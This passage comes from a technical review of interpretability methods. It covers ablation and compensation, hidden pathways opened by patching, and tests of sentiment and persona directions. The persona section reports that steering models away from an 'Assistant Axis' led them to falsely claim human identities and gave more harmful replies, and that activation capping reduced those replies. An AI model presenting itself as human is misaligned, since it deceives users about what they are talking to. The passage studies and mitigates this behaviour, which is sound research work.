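A researcher can test for compensation by ablating the component while freezing later parts at their outputs from the intact run. In the worked example, freezing all later parts, including the final normalisation, gives a logit of 0 + 1.0 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 4.0. This is a drop of 2.0, the head's full direct effect. Freezing only the later attention heads gives a drop of about 1.2 instead of 0.6, so those heads accounted for roughly 0.6 of the repair.

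*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names. Three heads copy the right name to the output, yet ablating all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze those eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' increased contribution had been partly compensating for the ablation.

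Another test is to ablate the backups as well. Removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Finding unknown backups is harder. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely inactive backup can match an irrelevant part on every measurement of that part. They therefore remove the main heads first, then ablate each remaining head and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablating them has grown. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94% fell to 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the main heads in particular.

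The ranking is less reliable outside this well-studied circuit. It agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. A search that finds no backup is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Freezing also has a drawback. If a neuron normally cancels part of a head's output, freezing it makes it keep cancelling output that has been removed. The frozen run shows how much the later parts responded, but it is no more natural than the ablated run.

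### Removing a direction wherever it returns

A later layer can also rebuild a removed direction. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives a clear example in Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes each text through the same 48 layers four times. Removing the direction for a concept that the answer depended on changed none of the model's 42 correct answers when done in the second pass alone, but left only 71% correct when done in the second, third and fourth passes. Removing an unrelated word's direction changed no answers.

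When the second-pass removal covered the ten directions that best reconstructed each state, the model could not rebuild enough of what was removed, and only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. Removing ten directions for random words instead left at least 87% correct. A narrow removal can therefore have no effect because the next pass repairs it.

Ordinary transformers don't repeat their layers, but the same concern led *From Behavior to Mechanism* to remove its "derailing" direction at all 80 layers. A single direction may not work at every layer, however. Across 493 combinations of concept and model, *Geometric Evolution Maps* compared concept directions at the start and end of the regions of layers where the concepts form, and found an average cosine of 0.285. By the formula given earlier, removing a direction with that cosine to the class difference leaves √(1 − 0.285²), or 96%, of the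 distance between the classes, so fitting a new direction at each layer is safer than reusing one at every layer.

### Redundancy without compensation

Sometimes no later part of the model responds to the removal, because the information was in two places from the start. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose the state is (y, y) and a probe reads the first entry. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry, and so can any later layer that was already using that entry. Freezing the later layers would make no difference here, since their outputs have not changed.

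Jiang trained small networks of five designs, including transformers, on two tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, such as whether the bits read so far contain an odd number of ones. Removing a single probe direction reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Jiang then repeatedly trained new probes and removed their directions, as in amnesic probing, until the probes did no better than guessing or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of task and design, this reduced accuracy above chance by between 78% and 98%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

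Redundancy can also be spread over many neurons. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating one unit that distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words changed the prediction error by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the direction that many such units share increased the error 148 times as much as removing a random direction. Random directions are a weak control, so the ratio overstates the result, but it does show that the single-unit test missed something that affects the model's predictions.

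The replacement value can also make the effect small, without any redundancy or compensation. Suppose a resampled value comes from a prompt with a similar answer, and the head's direct effect falls only from 2.0 to 1.4. The logit then drops by 0.6, just as in the worked example, but no later part has compensated. A researcher can catch this by measuring the head's direct effect again after the ablation. Trying a second replacement value also helps.

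### A test in which repair cannot occur

A researcher can avoid compensation by editing the final state and passing it straight to the output step. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* did this with a one-layer transformer that predicts which brackets may come next in a string that interleaves six kinds of brackets. A probe had found a direction for the number of brackets of a given kind that were still open. Removing that direction reduced the share of strings with every prediction correct to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

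This shows that the output step uses something along that direction. The paper also takes the collapse as a sign that no alternative encoding partly compensates for the loss. But the output step has fixed weights, so it can't start using a second copy of the count even if the state contains one. Fitting a new probe to the edited states would show whether a copy remains. The experiment also can't show how the network would respond if the direction were removed earlier, which the paper leaves to future work.

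This design measures only the direct effect, because no later layers can respond to the removal. It would therefore miss most of what an early layer does in a large model. In Chinchilla 7B, ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect on the output.

### What a null result permits

If the output stays the same after an ablation, the model can produce this behaviour without the component, for these prompts and with this replacement value. The intact model may still use the component. In the Llama 2 test, for example, removing the leading components at layer 6 left the final answers unchanged, but the edit affected only the last token, and the model could have recovered the information from earlier tokens in the 26 layers that followed.

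A null result also means little if the intact model can't do the task. Huginn, another looped model in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, correctly answered none of eight questions about the author of a passage, so an ablation could not have lowered its score.

For a null result to count against a component, the intact model should do well on the task, and a new probe should fail on the edited states. The result should also hold when the researcher freezes later parts and when the removal covers every layer where the information could return. The first two conditions held for one of Jiang's networks. After the removal of 23 directions, a new probe distinguished odd from even with only 51.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, yet the network solved the task as well as before. This is good evidence that the network did not need a linearly readable answer at that layer, though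 it might still have used the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

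## When the intervention produces behaviour the model does not normally produce

Later layers can compensate for the removal of a component, which hides the fact that the model uses it. An intervention can also cause the opposite error by activating a hidden pathway, a route through the network that is inactive on natural inputs. If this pathway produces exactly the predicted output, the result seems to confirm the proposed meaning, although the model doesn't normally work that way. Most of the evidence for this concerns patching and directions that researchers trained to have an effect, so it is unclear how much of it applies to plain removal.

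### How a patch can open an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* illustrates the problem with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. For an input x, the network computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then

output = 2 × second value + third value.

The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could change the output, but it is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

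Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by 4 along the ignored direction and by 0 along the dormant one. Copying either of the first two values from one run to the other doesn't change the output, but patching along an equal mixture of the two directions, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), does. The states differ by 2.83 units of v, and adding 2.83v to (1, 0, 1) raises the first two values by 2 each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

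The network now gives the answer for the other input, as if v carried the input, even though the third value, which actually carries it, is still 1. The ignored value determined how far the patch moved the state. The output changed because the patch moved the dormant value away from 0, which no natural input does.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model chooses between two names and has to keep track of which came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it gives the correct output for the other input. They applied it inside the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The block computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix to get an update of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the update.

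| What the researchers patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the update | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All 3,072 hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |

The negative figure means the model favoured the right name slightly more than before. So one direction appeared to carry the order of the names, but the whole block containing it did not.

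DAS avoided this problem in the residual stream after the same layer, where it found a direction that lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. Keeping only the part of this direction that the relevant attention heads can read still lowered the difference by 127.5%. The researchers therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which combines all earlier updates at a position.

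### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test that drops the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output. In the tiny network, both sides agree that the third value carries the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched with only the second part, the output went from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the right direction.

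This figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Scaled up to length 1, it becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it moves the output all the way to 5. But the part of the mixture v that affects the output also becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45) when scaled, so both directions then pass the test. If a network outputs a single number, that number depends on only one direction, so the test can't distinguish a correct direction from an incorrect one. The block in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, so the same test is more informative there.

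Wu and colleagues also argue that natural states vary along many directions that later layers ignore, and that a meaningful direction may overlap with these. They see the reported effects as facts about how networks represent things.

They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed only 4.2% of answers. They note that a logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 usually favours the right name by 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1. The patch therefore had a substantial effect, but one too small to change most answers.

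Their criticism of a second experiment, on recalling facts, seems stronger. In that experiment, the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may produce only that one answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, since its test sentences used new names, objects and wording.

Both sides accept that the effect can depend on variation that doesn't affect the block's output, but they disagree about what follows. One reading is that the block contains two signals about name order that normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* treats this as possible but less likely, partly because DAS found an even more effective direction after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as interesting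 evidence of latent structure. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that appeared at a conference in 2024.

It is easier to tell whether the model normally uses the component than whether "illusion" is the right word. Patching the whole block hardly changed the model's answer, so on these sentences the block passes on little net information about the order of the names.

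### Harmless and harmful departures from natural states

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions, including DAS and replacing a state with its SAE reconstruction, produce states that differ from those produced by natural inputs. For many claims, the difference is harmless if it doesn't change the result of later computation, for example because it lies along a direction that later computation ignores. It can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway.

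Their example is a small network that sorts states into classes A and B. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Three units each compute a weighted sum of the four numbers and pass it on only if it is positive. If any unit is active, the answer is A. The third unit computes

first + second − third − fourth,

which is 0 or less for all four states, so it is never active.

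Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit computes 0.5. The other two units stay inactive, so the network answers A only because of a unit that no natural state activates. Adding the same vector to the other class B state also makes the network answer A, but through the first unit, which class A states activate. The same intervention can therefore act through a normally active unit on one input and through a hidden pathway on another.

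A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. With natural states, the answer becomes C only when the signal exceeds 1.25, but after the intervention that activated the third unit, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tried only signals below 0.75 would think the intervention had no side effect.

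Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network itself tells A from B in this way, but not the weaker claim that adding this vector makes the network answer A. Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful. They trained DAS to produce more natural states without losing accuracy, but they warn that this reduces the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it.

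### Planting pathways to see which tests detect them

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions relied on a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by building hidden pathways into GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject-verb agreement, where "The keys near the cabinet" calls for "are", and gender, where "The king from Paris said that" calls for "he".

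Each added pathway responds only when a later layer's state goes further along a chosen direction than it does for any prompt in the test set, so adding the pathways did not change the model's answers to any of these prompts. The researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions and compared the results with the pathways switched on and off. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the intended answer only with the pathways on.

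An obvious way to find such cases is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested two distances, one to the nearest natural state and one to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. They scored both with AUROC, which is the AUC described earlier, so guessing gives 0.5. On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on either task.

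Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking shift can change the answer through a planted pathway, while genuine successes often need a larger shift. If so, the below-chance scores partly reflect how strong and easily triggered Liu and Chen made the pathways. The result still shows that staying close to natural states does not guarantee a natural mechanism.

Their alternative looks at what happens after the intervention. For each neuron in the later feed-forward blocks, they recorded its normal range over natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the intervention. They then repeated the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, which means replacing any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The pathway's estimated contribution is

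(logit difference after the intervention − logit difference with clamping) / typical natural logit difference,

or 0 if clamping doesn't lower the logit difference. Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 3.0 in favour of "she", clamping reduces it to 0.5, and 2.0 is typical of natural prompts. The contribution is 2.5 / 2.0 = 1.25, so activity outside the normal ranges supplied more than a typical natural preference.

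| Planted pathway | Models | AUROC of clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes some neurons outside their normal range | All four | 0.82–1.00 |
| Keeps every neuron within its normal range | Three larger models | 0.39–0.70 |
| Keeps every neuron within its normal range | GPT-2, gender | 0.54 |
| Keeps every neuron within its normal range | GPT-2, agreement | 0.94 |

The scores in the first row are high partly because of how the researchers defined a wrong-mechanism success. Some of these pathways consist of new neurons that are always 0 on natural prompts, so clamping switches them off, which is close to the definition of such a success.

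In the harder cases, the pathway spreads its influence over 128 neurons. Their values could each occur naturally but not together, and clamping neurons one at a time doesn't correct the combination. Moving each later layer's activity towards nearby natural examples before clamping helped in most of the larger models, with scores of 0.73 to 0.85, but it failed on the gender task in Qwen (0.48) and hardly helped in GPT-2 (0.57).

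Trained directions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range. Depending on the model and pathway, 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty didn't prevent DAS from relying on the pathways when Liu and Chen barred it from the parts of the state that carried the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on a planted pathway.

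These results show what can happen when such pathways exist. To find out whether real models have them, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted successes with a contribution above 1. With ordinary patching, the addition of average differences, and unrestricted DAS, these cases made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

Qwen gave a different result when the researchers restricted DAS by excluding the direction it would normally find and the leading principal components. On subject-verb agreement, about 30% of successes exceeded the threshold, both with one principal component excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes of restricted DAS exceeded the threshold with one component excluded. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because they could not check them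 against a known answer and because clamping may itself trigger compensation in later layers.

The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that involve neurons outside their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of that kind, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

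In GPT-2, patching the learned direction had an effect that patching the whole block didn't have. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that directions trained with DAS often have such an excess effect, and traced most of the excess to the training objective.

Their argument starts from an approximation that holds for small changes. Let Δ be the difference between the states of two inputs, and g the gradient of the logit difference. Replacing the whole state changes the logit difference by about g · Δ. Patching along a direction d moves the state by (d · Δ)d, which changes the logit difference by about (g · d)(d · Δ). A full set of directions at right angles splits Δ into parts that add up to Δ, so their effects also add up:

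g · Δ = (g · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (g · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + …

If the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the other parts must have a combined effect of −2. The first part's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the concept more cleanly.

For example, let the two inputs differ by Δ = (4, 0), and let g = (1, 1), so the output responds equally to both numbers. Replacing the whole state has an effect of 4. The direction halfway between Δ and g is (0.92, 0.38). Patching along it moves the state by (3.41, 1.41), which has an effect of 4.83. The rest of the change is (0.59, −1.41), with an effect of −0.83. Patching along this direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole state because it adds 1.41 to the second number, which is the same for both inputs. The rest of the change would have removed that 1.41.

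If instead g = (0, 1), the output does not depend on the only number in which the inputs differ, so replacing the whole state has no effect. The halfway direction is now (0.71, 0.71), and patching along it moves the state by (2, 2) and has an effect of 2. These are the same movements as in the tiny network, so the dormant-pathway case is an extreme form of the same geometry.

Replacing the whole state at the last position after the last layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, because the output depends only on that state. This makes the final state a good place to test the argument. On a film review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the whole state did. Across fourteen models, each model's median ratio was between 1.64 and 3.00.

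Tanyel and Ayvaz had trained these directions with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the intended answer even after the patch has matched the effect of the whole state. They then changed only the objective, so that training penalised any difference from the effect of replacing the input. From the same starting points, the directions now differed from that effect by a median of 3.0%. How much excess a learned direction shows therefore depends on the objective, up to a limit set by the network.

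For tasks with two fixed answers, the possible excess depends mainly on the angle θ between the average difference in state and the direction that the output reads. The largest effect of one direction is about

½ × (1 + 1 / cos θ)

times that of the whole state. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of 3.3.

Earlier in the network, replacing the direction learned by cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than replacing the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and place in the sentence. For example, at the verb of the film review in layer 10, replacing the whole state had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while replacing the learned direction had 86%. Much of this excess came from changing how strongly later layers attended to the patched word. Most of the excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole state at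 the same place. On most tasks, using the difference between class averages, which involves no such training, also had roughly the same effect as replacing the whole state.

A direction isn't necessarily the wrong one because its effect exceeds that of the whole residual state. In GPT-2, intervening on the direction that passed the earlier checks lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while replacing the whole residual state lowered it by 123.6%. A small excess may also be noise. Tigges and colleagues reported that a learned sentiment direction had 109.8% of the whole-state effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%. They recommend always reporting the effect of the whole state beside that of a learned direction. This comparison shows how much of the effect the network itself produces at that place, though it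 doesn't settle the argument over illusions.

### What carries over to removal

Liu and Chen did not test ablation, and Tanyel and Ayvaz state that their numbers do not carry over to it, so the rates and ratios above are not estimates for removal tests. But removal can also open a hidden pathway. This happens in the tiny network when a researcher removes the mixture v instead of patching along it.

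| Operation | Hidden values for input 5 | Output for input 1 | Output for input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0, 5) | 1 | 5 |
| Plain projection | (2.5, −2.5, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean-preserving removal, average input 3 | (4, −1, 5) | 3 | 3 |

After either removal, the output no longer depends on the input, as one would expect if v carried the input. But the third value still carries the input in full. The removal has pushed the dormant second value away from 0 by just enough to cancel the difference. A removal can therefore have exactly the predicted effect even though the model never used the direction. Clamping the second value at 0, its only natural value, would expose the problem here, because the output for input 5 would be 5 again.

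The closest published experiment to this is also in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The researchers imitated a known method for inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL with the edit

h′ = h − (v · h) v,

where v can have any length. This is the projection formula with a dose equal to the squared length of v, so a v longer than 1 reverses the direction instead of just removing it. In several layers, the edit closely matched the original method. When the researchers kept only the part of v that the block's output reads, the edit achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. An edit of this form can therefore rely almost entirely on an ignored direction, though the researchers had fitted v to reproduce a particular change, which is not how one normally chooses a component to remove.

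The risk depends on how the researcher found the direction. If the researcher removes a principal component but preserves the mean, the typical shift along any direction can't exceed the natural spread along it, and states don't shift at all along a direction with no spread. The variance of natural states along any direction is a sum of contributions from all the principal components, and the removal deletes one term of that sum. In the tiny network, PC1 is (0.71, 0, 0.71), which contains none of the dormant value, and removing it deletes the input. The difference between two class averages doesn't contain the dormant value either, because that value is 0 in both averages.

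This protection applies only to texts like those used to compute the component. Plain projection can exceed the limit because it also subtracts the component's average amount. Normalisation can also undo the protection, particularly for dominant components, because it enlarges whatever remains after a large component is removed. A nearly dormant direction may then end up far outside its usual range. Even if the shift along each direction is of a normal size, the combination of shifts may be unusual.

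Directions from DAS, probes and SAEs have no comparable limit. For example, when two SAE features cancel, as described earlier, removing only one of them pushes the state in a new direction.

The additivity argument also applies to removal, again as an approximation for small changes. If m is the average state, mean-preserving removal of u changes the logit difference by about −(g · u)(u · (h − m)). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these changes add up to the change from replacing the whole state with m. Removing one direction can therefore change the logit difference more than replacing the whole state does, if the other directions normally offset part of its effect. Comparing the two is a check that takes little compute, although removing a dominant component may be too large a change for the approximation to hold.

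Training caused most of the threefold excess. PC1 is not selected for its effect, so there is no reason to expect an excess that large from it. But a researcher who ablates thousands of features and keeps the most damaging one is selecting for effect, as training does, and may favour features whose effect the rest of the state normally offsets.

The clamping test has to be adapted for removals. It takes each neuron's normal range from natural runs with the same answer, but a successful removal of sentiment should leave the model with no preference between "great" and "terrible". The ranges would therefore have to come from reviews that express no opinion. If clamping the later neurons to those ranges brought the preference back, the removal had probably worked through unnatural activity. If the preference didn't return, the removal might still depend on an unnatural combination of normal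 values, which clamping usually misses.

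## What tests of sentiment, persona and word meaning have found

Researchers have removed the sentiment direction, or closely related directions, from several models. The loss in sentiment classification ranged from under 1 percentage point beyond a matched control to 43 points. The main studies of persona and word meaning also found dominant components, but they tested them by adding or limiting directions, not removing them.

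### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) removed one direction from Pythia-2.8b in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the conference version of the work behind the film-review example. They had trained the direction with DAS on the adjectives in short artificial reviews. They tested the effect on real one-sentence film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Guessing would have given 50%. In each removal, they replaced a value with its average in every layer.

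| What they replaced | Where | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | Every token | 62% | 71% |
| Random directions | Every token | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Sentiment direction | Commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole state | Commas only | 81% | 17% |

Removing the sentiment direction only at commas caused nearly half of the total loss (18 of 38 points), even though commas express no sentiment themselves. The model evidently collects the sentiment of the preceding words at the commas. Replacing the whole state at the commas did about as much damage as replacing only the sentiment direction, so almost all the information the classification uses from commas seems to lie along that direction.

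Removing the direction also lowered accuracy on longer texts, from 100% to 57% on 2,000 film reviews, most of them several sentences long. The direction was learned from a few dozen adjectives, yet it accounted for most of the model's ability to classify these reviews.

Other methods found similar sentiment directions. In the model's first layer, the first principal component of the adjectives' states had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the trained direction and 0.80 with the difference between the class averages. So sentiment is roughly the dominant component by variance among these adjectives, though not necessarily in ordinary text.

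The evidence has gaps. The random directions probably contained very little of each state, so they were a weak baseline. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit, and their patching results on Pythia-1.4b give some reason for concern. Patching one trained direction reversed 53.5% of the answers on real reviews, but patching three together reversed only 39.4%. The main text also doesn't report how the ablation affected grammar or factual recall.

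Radwan directly removed the first principal component (PC1) of the nine emotion averages, using a plain projection at every layer and token. The test used 872 film-review sentences.

| Model | Accuracy before | After removing PC1 | Average loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.08 points |

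Radwan reports that the effect in Qwen3-8B is 196 standard deviations from the random baseline. But that baseline has only three directions per model, so by the counting rule described earlier, p can't be lower than 1/4. The random directions match PC1 in vector length, but not in how much of the state each removal takes away. A model too damaged to classify anything would also be expected to score about 50.5%, so the sentiment score alone can't establish what PC1 means.

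Adding the same axis could steer text from Llama and Mistral models but not from Qwen or Gemma models. Removing the axis caused the largest loss in one of the two families that adding it could not steer.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. They studied two small Qwen2.5 models and computed a direction for each of eight emotions, such as joy and anger, by subtracting the average state for the other seven. A probe given only the amounts of these eight directions told positive from negative tweets with 89% accuracy in one model and 91% in the other.

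The eight directions span at most seven dimensions. For each text, Khan and colleagues measured how much removing a random seven-dimensional space changed the states. They then removed just enough of the emotion space to change the states by the same amount. They repeated this with 50 random spaces per model.

| Texts | Extra accuracy lost, 0.5B model | Extra accuracy lost, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
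| 600 tweets | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |
| 600 film-review sentences | 0.66 points | 0.57 points |

Only the results for tweets remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Matching the size of the change to that of a random one made the intervention very small, because a random seven-dimensional space holds on average less than 1% of a state's squared length in both models. The removal took place at a single layer, so later layers could have rebuilt what was missing. The experiment shows that, for tweets, a change within the emotion space does more harm than a random change of the same size, but not that removing the whole space would do little.

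In a steering test, a direction defined by the difference between positive and negative emotions changed the models' sentiment answers less than the most effective of 50 random directions did. After the researchers removed the leading principal components of neutral text from it, it changed the answers more than any of the 50, possibly because the original direction contained variation common to all text, which took up part of the fixed steering strength.

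These results conflict less than they appear to, because the large losses came from removing a direction at every layer and the small ones from partially removing a direction at one layer. A single direction may also miss part of the concept. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a shared sentiment direction from differences that depend on how the sentiment is used, which it describes with small subspaces. Information of that kind could help explain why accuracy stayed above chance after some of the removals.

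### Persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main way a chat model's state changes when it plays a character. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined each instruction with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. They used a judge model to discard replies that did not express the role. They then averaged the states over each role's remaining replies and computed the principal components of these averages.

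PC1 had roles like bard, ghost and leviathan at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The roles' positions along PC1 were almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair. For PC2, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

The researchers then located the model's default persona, the helpful assistant that replies when nobody assigns a role. It was only 3% of the full range from one end of PC1, but at least 27% from either end of each of the next nine components. They concluded that PC1 roughly measures closeness to the default assistant.

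PC1 is dominant here in the sense that it explains the most variance among role averages. In ordinary chat replies, all the persona components together explained between 19% and 34% of the variance, so the PC1 of the role averages may not be the PC1 of the raw states.

#### Why they used a contrast vector

For most experiments, Lu and colleagues replaced PC1 with a contrast vector they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average default state minus the average state over roles that the model fully adopted. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in all three models.

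Their reason is that PC1 may not have the same meaning in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, PC1 did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, and the default persona was not at either end. The contrast vector is defined by the difference between the default persona and the roles, so that difference doesn't need to account for the most variance.

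With a cosine of 0.71, the two directions can also behave differently. By the formula given earlier, removing PC1 leaves √(1 − 0.71²), or 70%, of the distance between the default persona and the average role. A researcher who projected out PC1 and found little change therefore could not conclude that the model ignores the distinction between the two.

#### Adding and limiting the axis

The steering test used 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models normally adopt while still describing themselves as AI. Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the axis at every token in a middle layer and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen in the role of debugger gave its own name and said who had developed it. After moderate steering away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

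All three models took on new personas more often when steered this way. Qwen tended to invent a human life, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. At extreme steering strengths, Llama and Gemma shifted to a theatrical style with mystical, poetic prose. Steering with PC1 had similar effects, except that Qwen invented human experiences more often and sounded mystical less often.

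The moderate effect fits the proposed meaning well, because a model that moves away from its default persona should identify less with it. The theatrical style is harder to interpret, because it might be a natural extreme of the same axis, whose far end includes bards and ghosts, or it might come from pushing the state beyond its usual range. Measuring the effect at several strengths, and scoring quality separately, would help distinguish these explanations.

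Lu and colleagues also limited the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum amount, they changed each state h to

h′ = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v.

Suppose τ is 5. A state with 8 units of v stays the same, because min(8 − 5, 0) = 0. A state with 3 units is raised to 5. This operation, called activation capping, keeps states from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis but preserves all other variation along it. It is much gentler than removal, which would give every state the same amount of v.

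They set τ to the 25th percentile of the amounts in their role-play data, which is close to the typical amount for the default assistant. They applied the limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that often led to harmful replies, the limit cut the rate of those replies by nearly 60%. Scores on instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. Limiting PC1 instead of the contrast vector reduced harmful replies less.

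The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the limit, so the trade-off may be somewhat worse on new prompts. They checked the chosen settings on a few long conversations, where the model with the limit also avoided harmful replies.

#### What else the axis could mean

Measurements without any intervention support the claim that models normally move along the axis. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code, and drifted away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. A model's position on the axis in one reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often its next reply to a harmful question was harmful.

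The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the demon role led to more harmful replies, so the axis does not simply measure harmfulness. Lu and colleagues also added the axis to two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. When these models completed sentences such as "My job is to", they described more supportive and professional occupations and fewer religious purposes. The axis therefore seems to build on a distinction between kinds of people that models learn before assistant training, so "being an AI" is not quite the right label for it.

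*Many Are My Names* (2026) suggests another possibility, that the Assistant Axis partly separates answering from storytelling. The paper steers a model with narrative-related SAE features and measures how the model's state moves along a similar contrast between assistant and role-play states. Strengthening these features moved the state towards role-play, and weakening them moved it towards the assistant. The paper uses this contrast only as a measure, so it does not test the Assistant Axis itself.

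The main text of *The Assistant Axis* does not compare the steering results with results from random directions or the other persona components. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they suggested meanings for those components by inspection and would need steering experiments to test them. It is therefore unclear how much of the persona change is specific to this axis.

### Word meaning

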